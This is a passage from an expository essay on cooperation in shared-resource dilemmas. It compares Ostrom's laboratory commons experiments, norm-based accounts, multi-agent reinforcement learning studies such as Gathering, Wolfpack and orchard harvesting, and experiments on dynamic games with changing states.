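The experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated the effects of talk and punishment by testing each alone and then both together. Eight players received either 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe investment and a common resource, which paid less per token as they put more into it.

If the group puts X tokens into the common resource, its gain over the safe investment is proportional to X(72 − X), which is greatest at 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. A player who puts in x tokens gains in proportion to x(72 − X). If the others put in Y tokens in total, the player gains most by putting in (72 − Y)/2. When all eight players choose this way, each puts in 8 tokens, so the group puts in 64 and gets just under 40% of the maximum gain.

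Players with 25 tokens are more tempted to break an agreement than players with 10. Suppose everyone has agreed to put in only 4.5 tokens on average. A player with 10 tokens can nearly double his gain by cheating and putting them all in, while a player with 25 can multiply his gain by two and a half by putting in about 20.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the results for players with 25 tokens:

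| | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fines | 21% | |
| One conversation | 55% | |
| A conversation before every round | 73% | |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation, then fines | 85% | 67% |
| A conversation and a vote for fines | 93% | 90% |

Players with 10 tokens earned 34% of the possible gain in silence and 99% if they could talk before every round.

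Players had to pay a fee to fine someone. They mostly fined those who had taken the most from the common resource, so the fines did some good. But they fined each other so much that the group ended up worse off than if fines had not been allowed. Some fines also seemed to be revenge against players suspected of imposing earlier ones. The result was very different when the group had a single conversation beforehand.

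The last row makes voting look slightly more effective than it is. It covers only the groups that chose to have fines, and all the players had played earlier versions of the game. Ostrom's 1998 paper reports that four of the six groups agreed to have fines, while the other two earned 56% of the possible gain. Groups that can agree on a system of fines may be better at cooperating anyway.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether letting people choose their own rules helps. Sutter and colleagues found higher contributions when people chose the rules. Bischoff found that groups allowed to vote on how heavily to patrol a fishery earned less than groups with a fixed patrol. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let players pay to divide a shared resource into private plots. They found no significant difference between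 groups that chose the division and groups that had it imposed on them.

It is clearer that talk does more than correct mistakes. Moir told players exactly which joint plan would earn the group the most, but this affected their choices only in the next round. If people overused the resource only because they didn't know the best plan, hearing it from the experimenter should have worked about as well as hearing it from each other. The announcement gave players the plan without anyone's promise to follow it.

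### A resource that grows back

In these games, every round began with the same resource, whatever the players had done in the previous one. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Ostrom had 165 people in 33 groups of five harvest a resource that changed as they used it.

Each player moved a figure around a 29-by-29 grid on a computer and pressed the space bar to collect the token in its cell, worth 2 cents. All players moved at the same time, for four minutes. The grid began with 210 tokens. New tokens appeared at a rate that depended on how many were left, and none appeared once the grid was empty. A group that grabbed every token right away would collect little more than the original 210. A group that let the tokens spread until they filled half the grid, kept them at that level, and collected the rest at the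 end could get about 665.

Every group played six of these periods. In three of them, which came first in half of the treatments and last in the other half, players could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could talk, punish, or do both. Players talked by typing messages in a chat room before a period started. They could punish at any moment while tokens remained on the screen, by giving up one token to take two from another player.

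Groups that began without talk or punishment emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and it stayed empty for the rest of the four-minute period. They emptied it even faster in the second and third periods.

Talking slowed the groups down. In the statistical analysis, being able to talk added at least 92 tokens to a group's harvest, from a base of just under 300, and the gain grew with each period of talking. The benefit also lasted, as groups that talked in the first three periods did not earn significantly less in the last three, when they could no longer talk.

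The participants were strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes, mostly about when and where to harvest. Many groups agreed that nobody would harvest for a set time, so that the tokens could multiply. Many fishing and forest communities use the same kind of rule, known as a closed season.

Punishment alone had an estimated effect on harvests of about 4 tokens, even before subtracting its cost, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Adding punishment to talk did not bring a significant further gain. Groups that began with both earned less once both were removed, unlike groups that had only talked. This happened only when players had used punishment, so Janssen and his colleagues suggest that using it erodes agreements. That may be right, but only six groups played in this order, and a group with a troublemaker would probably both punish more and stop cooperating sooner.

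### Why this limits what other punishment experiments show

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, the threat of punishment was enough to get most people to contribute fully. Each player's cooperation was a single number that everyone could see, and players punished each other in a separate stage immediately afterwards. Someone fined after giving 2 coins when the others gave 18 would have had little doubt about the reason.

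A punishment is hard to interpret unless people have already agreed on what counts as an offence. On Janssen's grid, a player who lost two tokens might have been punished for moving too fast, harvesting in the wrong place, or taking the last token in a patch. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that cooperation in such a world can consist of a long sequence of small actions, none of which counts as cooperating or defecting by itself.

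A rival explanation is that punishment was too expensive. Janssen's players paid half a token for each token they removed, compared with roughly 0.2 in Fehr and Gächter's game. Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that a lone punisher in a group of five never gains from punishing if it costs more than 0.25 per token removed, however envious he is. Fear of retaliation also deterred punishment. When players couldn't talk, they often gave it as their reason for holding back, and about one in eight punished players did retaliate.

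Price and fear could explain why people did not punish more, but not why the punishments they did pay for had so little effect. Punished players slowed down when groups could talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else when groups could not. The price was the same in both cases, so the difference was probably that punished players in the groups that could talk knew what they had done wrong.

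Simple games therefore show what punishment does once a group already agrees on what counts as cooperation. For people who share a fishery, reaching that agreement is a large part of the work of cooperating.

### Asking what is appropriate

Some theorists think that economists misdescribe how people decide. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished a "logic of consequences", in which a person compares the results of his options and picks the best, from a "logic of appropriateness". In the second, he asks what kind of situation he is in, what kind of person he is, and what someone like him does in a situation like this. A fisher may keep out of his neighbour's spot because it isn't his, without working out what he would gain by fishing there.

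In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people still act on preferences, but these are conditional. They prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. *A theory of appropriateness* (2024), by Joel Leibo and co-authors, departs further from economics by arguing that people mostly don't maximise a reward or utility. Instead, they do something closer to completing a pattern, based on what they have seen people like themselves do in similar circumstances.

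This view would explain some behaviour that the other views have trouble explaining. A player may give money to a computer because a public goods game resembles a collection for a shared project, and he knows that people are expected to give to a collection. A player may also keep a promise in the last round because the norm is to keep promises, even if he expects nothing in return.

### Does "they follow a norm" explain anything?

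Appealing to a norm often doesn't explain why people cooperate. If people contribute half their money, saying that they follow a norm of contributing half only describes what they did. Fehr and Schmidt's complaint about Binmore and Shaked's appeal to norms is fair wherever the only evidence for the norm is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The cases in this section are better because the rule came before the behaviour it is meant to explain. Ostrom's players agreed on a number of tokens before they chose, so she could count how often they broke the agreement. They broke it 25% of the time after one conversation, 13% when they talked before every round, and 4% when they had voted for fines. Fishing communities can say whose turn it is, so an observer who knows the rule can predict where each boat will be tomorrow. He could not predict this from knowing only how selfish or fair-minded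 the crews are. The rule therefore does more than redescribe the behaviour, but the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't show why the group adopted that rule or why anyone keeps it.

Formally, an economist can easily account for all this by adding a taste for conformity. The player's utility falls by a penalty γ (gamma) whenever he breaks the norm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so anyone with a γ above 1 will obey a norm of cooperation. If the penalty applies only when he expects his partner to obey as well, as in Bicchieri's account, two such players are in a Stag Hunt, much like two people who dislike inequality. Ostrom herself treats norms in this way, and describes the penalty as guilt if it is entirely self-inflicted and as shame if others know.

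Some of the evidence favours treating norms as preferences. Ostrom's 1998 paper reports that players who talked before every round broke their agreements 5% of the time when they had 10 tokens, and 13% when they had 25 and more to gain by cheating. If people simply did what was appropriate, the size of the temptation should matter little. Players also punished more when punishing was cheaper. Someone who thinks people do what is appropriate could reply that a large enough temptation makes it a different situation, but they would then need to specify in advance how large.

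Some evidence also suggests that people carry a general disposition from one situation to another. Fehr and Leibbrandt ran a public goods game with fishers who share a lake in northeastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in the game also used nets with a larger mesh, which lets young fish escape. A local custom about nets could not explain their contributions in the game. A preference for helping the group would explain both behaviours, but so would a broad norm of doing one's share.

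Even so, the formula with γ assumes that people dislike breaking the norm without specifying what the norm is, which is the most important part and will differ for each new fishery. Fehr and Schmidt's model made risky predictions because it used the same two weights everywhere. A model in which people prefer to follow the local rule, whatever it is, can't make such predictions unless the economist finds out the rule independently.

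Dislike of inequality cannot replace the missing rule either. Many irrigation systems allot water according to how much land a farmer owns, and some fishing communities assign fishing spots by lottery or by traditional use. These rules can give some people much more than others. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which takes equal payoffs as the standard, implies that the people who get less will resent them. An economist could instead take as the standard whatever shares the community considers legitimate, and would probably be right to, but the definition of fairness would then come from the norm.

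A fixed taste for conformity has more trouble explaining the effects of outside enforcement, because a fine should give people one more reason to hold back. Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy (2015), in *Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems*, describe an irrigation experiment by Javaid and Falk in Pakistan in which external sanctions made groups less efficient. In Colombia, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis had villagers play a game about harvesting from a forest. Villagers who faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, took more than those who were allowed to talk. Talk therefore worked better than a weakly enforced rule, but the comparison doesn't show that the rule was worse than having none. If fines do sometimes reduce restraint, the most likely reason is that people stop seeing restraint as an obligation to their neighbours and start seeing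 the fine as a charge they may decide to risk.

Norms help least when nobody recognises the situation. Janssen's players had never shared a grid of tokens before, so they had no custom to follow, and the groups that did not talk cleared the grid faster with practice. Before any group could agree to wait, someone in it had to notice that a patch grows back if left alone.

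## The view that cooperation is a skill that has to be learned

On this view, groups sometimes fail because their members can't yet do what cooperation requires. Some kinds of cooperation are easy once somebody has thought of them, such as waiting for a patch to grow back. Others take practice even when everyone agrees on them. Two hunters who have decided to catch a stag together, for example, still have to corner it. Conflict can also take skill, so a group may be peaceful only because nobody has learned how to profit from a fight.

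Leibo and colleagues begin with features of real dilemmas that a payoff table leaves out. Cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and is a property of a policy more than of a single act, and people can partly see what others are doing. The researchers add that someone who decides to cooperate must also know how, and that people often learn whether and how to cooperate at the same time.

The argument depends mainly on this last premise. If people could already carry out every policy, an economist could calculate what the players would earn from each combination of policies and analyse the resulting table, as with the two fishers who shared a lake. But if one policy is much harder to learn than the other, the players may never reach the outcome that an economist would predict from the table.

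### From policies to a payoff table

Suppose two players are in a Markov game that starts in state s. Under a given pair of policies, a player's long-run payoff is

V(s) = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the player's reward at step t, δ is the discount factor, and E means the average over chance events. Now take a set of cooperative policies and a set of selfish ones, with no policy in both, and pick one policy from each. The long-run payoffs from the possible pairings of these two policies are R(s), P(s), S(s) and T(s). The game and the two sets of policies together form a sequential social dilemma if there are states in which these four numbers satisfy the usual inequalities.

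To sort the policies, researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player attacks, and two cutoffs. Policies below the lower cutoff count as cooperative and those above the upper one as selfish. Policies in between count as neither.

Nobody can work out these payoffs by hand for a game with thousands of states, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them in four steps:

1. Train agents in different versions of the game, some of which favour cooperation and some of which favour selfishness.
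2. Label the resulting policies as cooperative or selfish.
3. Draw policies from each set and play them against each other for an episode in the version of interest.
4. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeat with new draws until the averages settle.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 each and reappear after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. A hit brings neither agent a reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself, and the selfish policy is to fire often.

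In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The selfish policy is to hunt alone.

The agents learned by Q-learning. For each action a and observation o, such an agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total reward that will follow. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

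Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + η[r + δ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. A small neural network stored the estimates. At first the agent always acted at random. Later it did so a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings.

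After 40 million steps of Gathering (40,000 episodes), agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed a rival for a long time, and seldom when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When training changed how often agents fired, it almost always increased it. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be farther away and still share it. Some pairs met first and then went after the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

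Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed is obvious. The fear arises because two agents that both fire take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires gets none. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on the settings.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves:

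| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| More stored experience to learn from | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

They explain the last row by how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but it needs skill to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because the wolves have to coordinate, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner. A larger network makes the harder policy easier to learn, whether that policy is aggression, as in Gathering, or cooperation, as in Wolfpack.

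Some of the peace in Gathering came from agents' lack of skill at attacking each other. Similarly, confused players in a public goods game contribute until they learn what contributing costs them.

### Does the extra detail change the prediction?

Leibo and colleagues accept that a simpler model is better unless the more complicated one leads to different conclusions. They argue that theirs does, because the same change to the agents had opposite effects in the two games, even though both can be Prisoner's Dilemmas.

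A defender of simple games could add skill to the payoff table, but he would have to know beforehand whether exploiting or cooperating is harder, because the payoffs alone don't show this. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose that a player who tries to exploit a cooperator gets 4 if he succeeds but only 2 if he fails. Trying then beats cooperating only if he succeeds more than half the time, so a clumsy player should cooperate. This reproduces the result from Gathering by assuming that exploiting is harder. For Wolfpack, the modeller would have to assume that cooperating is harder.

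The comparison between Gathering and Wolfpack is also loose, because two Prisoner's Dilemmas can differ in how strong the temptation is. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, keeping the rewards the same and changing only the surroundings. Two agents shared a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent received 25 if they reached the stag together. An agent received 2 for reaching a plant and lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. Its turn ended with its first reward or penalty. The stag moved towards the nearest agent in half of the eight versions and at random in the other half. The starting positions also varied.

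The agents learned to hunt the stag together much of the time when it approached them. But when it wandered, they settled for plants in three of the four versions and earned a total of about 4, when hunting together would have earned them 50. Training them twelve times as long and changing the learning method's settings did not help.

Yasir and colleagues compare this outcome to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, but that label does not fit their numbers. With rewards of 25, 2 and −1, hunting has the higher expected reward if the partner is at least 12% likely to hunt. They also estimated payoff tables from trained policies, in which mutual hunting yielded between 8 and 15, foraging about 2 and hunting alone less than 1. Even with those payoffs, a 20% likelihood is enough. By the usual definition, hunting was the risk-dominant choice, so caution about the partner does not explain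 why the agents gave up on it.

Two further results suggest that the agents had never learned to hunt. When Yasir and colleagues trained them for a while with no reward for plants and then restored it, the agents went on to earn far more than they could have by foraging. A single program that controlled both agents also did poorly in the same three versions, and distrust between partners could not have been the cause. This second result is the best evidence for the skill view, because players with perfectly aligned interests would have failed too.

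### Why more patient agents fought more

The first row of the table above shows that patience made agents less cooperative in Gathering, whereas in a repeated game it supports cooperation by giving more weight to future retaliation. This is probably because firing uses up time in which the agent could be picking apples, and benefits the agent only later, while the rival is away. An apple 50 steps ahead is worth 0.61 of an apple now with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but only 0.005 with a discount factor of 0.9, so an impatient agent has almost no reason to fire. When apples were very plentiful, patient agents did not fire either, because they could not have eaten any faster alone.

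The agents also could not retaliate for past attacks, because their policies depended only on what they could see at that moment. An agent could react to a rival that was aiming at it, but not to an attack a hundred steps earlier. This ruled out threats such as Grim and tit-for-tat, and without them patience only increased the value of getting rid of the rival. Similarly, the two countries in the Great Fish War overfish, however patient they are, if each reacts only to the fish stock.

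This does not explain why patient wolves in Wolfpack waited for a partner less. Waiting is also an investment, so one would expect them to do it more, and Leibo and colleagues do not suggest a reason for the result.

Even a little memory can restore the usual lesson. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learners that remember the previous round. These can learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they did not. Someone who exploits a Pavlov partner gets T once, then P once, and then returns to cooperation. Cooperating throughout is better if

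δ > (T − R)/(R − P),

which is 1/2 for the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that the learners can move from permanent defection to cooperation if they start out optimistic enough about cooperating. Mutual defection pays poorly, so their estimate of the value of defecting falls until cooperation looks better and they try it. At first they defect after every round of mutual cooperation, but their estimate of the value of doing so also falls, and they stop. The proof assumes that both players use the same set of estimates, so they tend to change their behaviour together, which is not guaranteed for two separate learners.

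Other researchers gave agents a direct way to retaliate. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), Lerer and Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to sequential dilemmas. Their agents learned a cooperative and a selfish way of playing, and switched between them in response to the partner's behaviour.

Patience can also help players cooperate without retaliation if they stand to lose something they share. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, modelled a group whose environment may collapse. They found that concern for the future could turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem, or even make cooperation the dominant choice. The collapse had to be severe and distant enough, and under other conditions even strong concern changed nothing. In Gathering, the apples always came back,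 so there was no collapse for patient agents to avoid.

### Learning to share an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues put the same kind of agents in a world where overuse does lasting harm. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and an area picked clean stays bare until the episode ends. The agents can again fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The game closely resembles the grid of tokens that Janssen and his colleagues gave to groups of people.

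A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three stages:

| Stage of training | What the agents did | What happened to the apples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about episode 900 | wandered, then learned to head for the apples; stopped firing | plentiful throughout |
| About 900 to 1,500 | picked as fast as they could | gone about halfway through the episode |
| After about 1,500 | fired at each other more and more | recovered and lasted to the end |

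At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. They ruined the orchard because they had all become better at finding apples. Janssen's silent groups also cleared their grid faster with practice.

The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because the agents learned to remove competitors with the beam, not because they learned restraint. They first removed competitors when apples were scarce, and later did so when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. In a version without the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

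Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that fired with policies that did not. Late in training, an agent got more reward by firing, however many of the others fired, but the group would have got the most reward with seven agents not firing. The use of force had therefore created a new social dilemma, even though it had saved the apples.

When only one agent in twelve could fire, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while they mostly stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues then let every agent fire but put walls around parts of the map. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it took most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up. Where regions were harder to close off, learning first brought no such advantage,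 and earnings were more equal.

Fishing communities also divide resources into territories, and Janssen and Ostrom saw laboratory groups do the same. But people can agree on boundaries by talking, while these agents could keep others out only by shooting them. The experiments by Perolat and colleagues support the claim that trial and error can preserve the resource, but with constant conflict and, where the land allows it, great inequality. That is a narrower claim than their suggestion that trial and error may sometimes be enough to use a commons well, without any advanced thinking.

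### How much depends on the modeller's choices

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a public summary of Gathering and Wolfpack, describes the trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational agent of economics. That goes too far, because an agent that settles for a reward of 2 when it could have had 25 is not maximising its rewards. Leibo and colleagues are more careful in the original paper, saying that their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit, not deliberation.

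These agents also start with no knowledge and must learn what cooperating consists of, whereas people already know how to follow a moving target or take turns. The agents had 40,000 episodes to learn in. The participants in Janssen's experiment had six periods of four minutes, and groups that could talk improved almost at once. A policy that is hard for a network with two layers of 32 units to learn may be trivial for a person. The skill view is most plausible for tasks that people also find hard, such as judging how fast a fish stock recovers, and only tests with human players can show which tasks those are.

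The labels are another weakness. Leibo and colleagues took their "cooperative" Gathering policies from agents trained where apples were plentiful or removals were brief. Those agents may have been peaceful because they had never needed to fight, so the estimate of S partly measures how an inexperienced agent fares against a practised attacker. Different cutoffs or training conditions could produce a different payoff table, and perhaps no dilemma.

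*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) offers a measure that does not depend on such labels. The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep, giving the rest to each other, while still resolving the dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player who keeps a share k gets 4k by exploiting a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so k can be at most 75%. The limit is the same against a defector. For larger games, researchers estimate the level by training agents, so the estimate still depends on what those agents learn.

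The most serious problem with this view is that whether agents cooperate depends on how they learn. In a fruit-gathering game, *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used agents that judged how cooperative their opponent was from its behaviour, including how often it fired. These agents reached full cooperation even when both began as defectors. *PPO-ACT* (2025) compared learning methods in a public goods game between neighbours on a grid. With PPO, a widely used method, almost all agents ended up cooperating or almost all defected. With Q-learning, cooperation rose gradually as contributions became more productive, but never passed 60%. Agents using standard PPO also failed to discover cooperation when contributions were less productive, although agents that first practised with more productive contributions could sustain it.

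Such simulations are noisy, take a lot of computing power and have many adjustable settings. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, note that the field still has no general theory of which details of a learning method affect how a group behaves. Until it does, an experiment with one method can show that difficulty in learning could prevent cooperation, but not how often this happens among people.

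### Learning to influence other learners

If an agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, those surroundings keep changing, because the others are learning too. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main challenges of the field.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues built agents that anticipate each other's learning. Before changing its own policy, each agent estimates how its partner's policy will change in response. Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although each pursued only its own reward.

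*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how cooperation can develop from extortion. An agent that can watch a simpler learner over many games learns to extort it by cooperating just often enough to make the other's cooperation worthwhile, while keeping the larger share. When two extorters meet, each faces a partner who rewards cooperation, so both learn to cooperate more and neither keeps an advantage.

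The sophisticated agents could not escape mutual defection in groups without simple ones, because they never saw how their own conduct changed what a learner did later. Foerster's agents also earned little when they anticipated too many steps of their partner's learning, because each treated its partner as a simple learner and tried to extort it.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the same effect with simpler training. Their agents could remember the whole game. They spent half their games with another learner and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. An agent therefore had to work out what its partner was like and adapt during the game. This made it vulnerable to extortion, and once again mutual extortion turned into cooperation. Agents that knew their partner's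 identity from the start ended up defecting, as did agents that trained only with other learners. (Each game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so strict reasoning backwards from the last round would have ruled cooperation out. Weis and colleagues considered this long enough for their small networks to behave as though the game had no end, which means that the cooperation may partly depend on the networks' limits.)

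Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to one extra term in the learning rule. Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage in round t, meaning how much better its choice turned out than its average prospects at that point, and let A₂(t) be the same for its partner. An ordinary learner becomes more likely to repeat choices with a high A₁(t). Theirs uses

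A₁(t) + bδ · [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …] · A₂(t),

where b sets the strength of the new term. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, it becomes more likely to do things that help its partner. If it has gone badly, the agent becomes more likely to do things that hurt its partner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the result looks much like tit-for-tat. The method also worked in a seven-player game of harvesting apples, where the best of ten trained agents scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative.

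The new term resembles Rabin's theory of fairness, in which people reward kindness and punish hostility. But Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that every agent maximises its own reward and expects the others to do the same. An economist who watched these agents play might well conclude that they had social preferences.

Agents can also use this skill to exploit others. In one game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model trained to influence its opponent's learning earned an average of 2.98, while the opponent earned 1.01. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other but took advantage of simpler learners, including in a game about cleaning a polluted river. Cooperation emerged when both sides could influence each other, so if only a few members of a group have the skill, they may exploit the rest.

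## Do people cooperate differently when their choices change the next round?

If people ignored how their choices affect later rounds, economists could study a fishery with a payoff table for a single season. The five views differ on whether that would work. Self-interested people who look ahead should respond strongly to these effects. Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out later rounds, so by itself it implies that people will behave the same way in any two rounds with the same payoffs. People who are confused or unskilled might miss the effects, at least at first. People who follow a norm should change their behaviour only if they think a different norm applies.

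### When the players control the next state

Vespa and Wilson (2018), in *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games*, tested this with 252 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma that could be in a low or a high state. The high state paid more, and its temptation was mild for some students and strong for others. These were the payoffs in cents:

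| | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | 100 | 125 | 30 | 60 |
| High state, mild temptation | 180 | 250 | 75 | 150 |
| High state, strong temptation | 180 | 300 | 25 | 150 |

After each round, the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing. Some pairs' choices determined the state. These pairs began in the low state, moved up if both players cooperated and dropped back if both defected. For other pairs, each new state was random, with equal odds. The remaining pairs stayed in one state for a whole game.

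When the temptation is strong, the rule for changing states determines whether two selfish players can sustain cooperation in the high state. The middle columns show the total a player in the high state can expect to earn if their partner plays Grim. The last column shows how often people cooperated, across both states, in the final five of their 15 games.

| What sets the next state | Keep cooperating | Defect now | Actual cooperation |
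|---|---|---|---|
| The players' choices | 720 | 548 | 61% |
| Chance | 600 | 615 | 38% |
| Nothing, because it is fixed | 720 | 750 | 35% |

A defector gets 300 immediately under all three rules. If the state is fixed, he then gets 150 a round for as long as the game lasts. If the players' choices set the state, he gets 150 once, and then mutual defection sends the pair back to the low state, where he gets 60 a round.

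With the mild temptation, selfish players could sustain cooperation under every rule, and cooperation rates were much closer together, at 63%, 56% and 60%. So the stronger temptation reduced cooperation by 18 to 25 percentage points when players could not influence the state, but by only 2 points when they could.

Many people apparently understood from the instructions alone that their choices would affect the next round. In the first round of their first game, 76% of those who controlled the state cooperated, compared with 38% to 64% of those who began in the low state under the other rules, depending on the rule and the temptation. This is some evidence against the views that stress confusion and skill, although a game with two states and two choices is about as easy as a Markov game can be.

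The self-interested account predicts most of this, but it doesn't explain all of the cooperation. In the high state with the strong temptation, people cooperated 21% of the time when the state was fixed and 26% of the time when it was random, even though no equilibrium supports cooperation there.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people looked ahead for their own sake or their partner's. Compared with permanent defection, mutual cooperation raised a pair's earnings by 167% when they controlled the state, and by less than 40% otherwise. So people who wanted their partners to do well also had more reason to cooperate when they controlled the state. Fairness can explain the result if fair-minded people think about total earnings over the game, but that explanation assumes the same foresight as one based on self-interest.

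One result fits neither account well. When the state was fixed, the low-state game was the same whether the high state had a mild or a strong temptation. Yet by the end of the session, both players opened with cooperation in 55% of low-state games in the mild version and 32% in the strong one, a gap that was absent at the beginning. Vespa and Wilson found that people who had played more high-state games cooperated less in the low state afterwards, so experience of a game in which cooperation was difficult seems to have reduced cooperation in the easier one.

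The same thing happened within games when chance moved pairs between states. Among pairs that cooperated in round one and were in the low state in round five, both players cooperated in round five in 79% of pairs if the high state had a mild temptation, but in 43% if it had a strong one. Players could have treated each state separately and kept cooperating in the low state while defecting in the high one. Instead, they seem to have formed a general expectation about their partners. If fishers do the same, a fishery where people stop limiting their catch when fish are plentiful could see them stop in lean years too.

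### Why a shared stock is harder

*An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) found that cooperation was much harder to achieve in a laboratory version of the Great Fish War, a shared-resource game. Even when people had a lot to gain from cooperating, their most common behaviour fitted equilibrium strategies that depend only on the current stock, not on what anyone did before, like those of the two countries in the original game. These strategies became less common as the gains from cooperation grew.

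Both results can be true, because someone can respond to the state without cooperating in any lasting way. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, used another two-state game that illustrates this. The low state had the same payoffs as above, and in the high state R was 200, T was 280, S was 130 and P was 190. Two selfish players with no memory would cooperate in the low state to reach the high one, defect there, drop back and repeat the cycle. With the same 3/4 chance of another round, this earns each of them a weighted average of 139 cents a round, compared with 175 if they always cooperate. These players understand that their choices change the next round, and they cooperate half the time, but they don't reward each other for past restraint or punish each other for past greed.

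About a fifth of the sequences of choices in that game fitted this pattern. Most players tried to do better by basing their choices on what their partner had done. The puzzle is why people used their memory in this game but mostly did not in the shared-resource game.

One reason seems to be that the harm is indirect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector hurts his partner immediately. When Vespa and Wilson changed the payoffs so that a player's choice could hurt the other only by changing the state, memoryless play became more common. Overfishing in the Great Fish War also does harm indirectly, by leaving fewer fish for the next year. Perhaps people don't think of a smaller stock as something their neighbour did to them, which would make reciprocity weakest in the kind of dilemma where it would be most useful.

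The number of states may be another reason. The shared-resource game could have many levels of stock, and a partner's restraint at one level is only weak evidence of what he will do at another. Vespa suggests that this uncertainty may have led people away from the efficient outcome. The way defection spread between the two states makes the idea plausible, but none of these experiments varied only the number of states.

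Lasting harm alone does not seem to prevent cooperation. Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018) compared a climate game in which pollution builds up with one in which it disappears after each round. On average, people cooperated about as much in both, but they cooperated less once a lot of pollution had accumulated.

These results fit the skill view better than those of the first experiment, because people coped with two states but struggled with many states. Self-interest is consistent with both sets of results, but only because it allows so many equilibria.

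### Costs that carry over and stocks that regrow

When choices in one round affect later rounds, a group can do badly even if its members fully understand the game. An experiment on shared wells shows why it matters to distinguish such failures from mistakes. *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, an early version of the study, describes the design. Two players ordered tokens for ten rounds, and each token cost one cent more than the one before. For some pairs, the price reset after each round. For others, it carried over to the next, just as pumping water from a well today leaves less water near the surface tomorrow.

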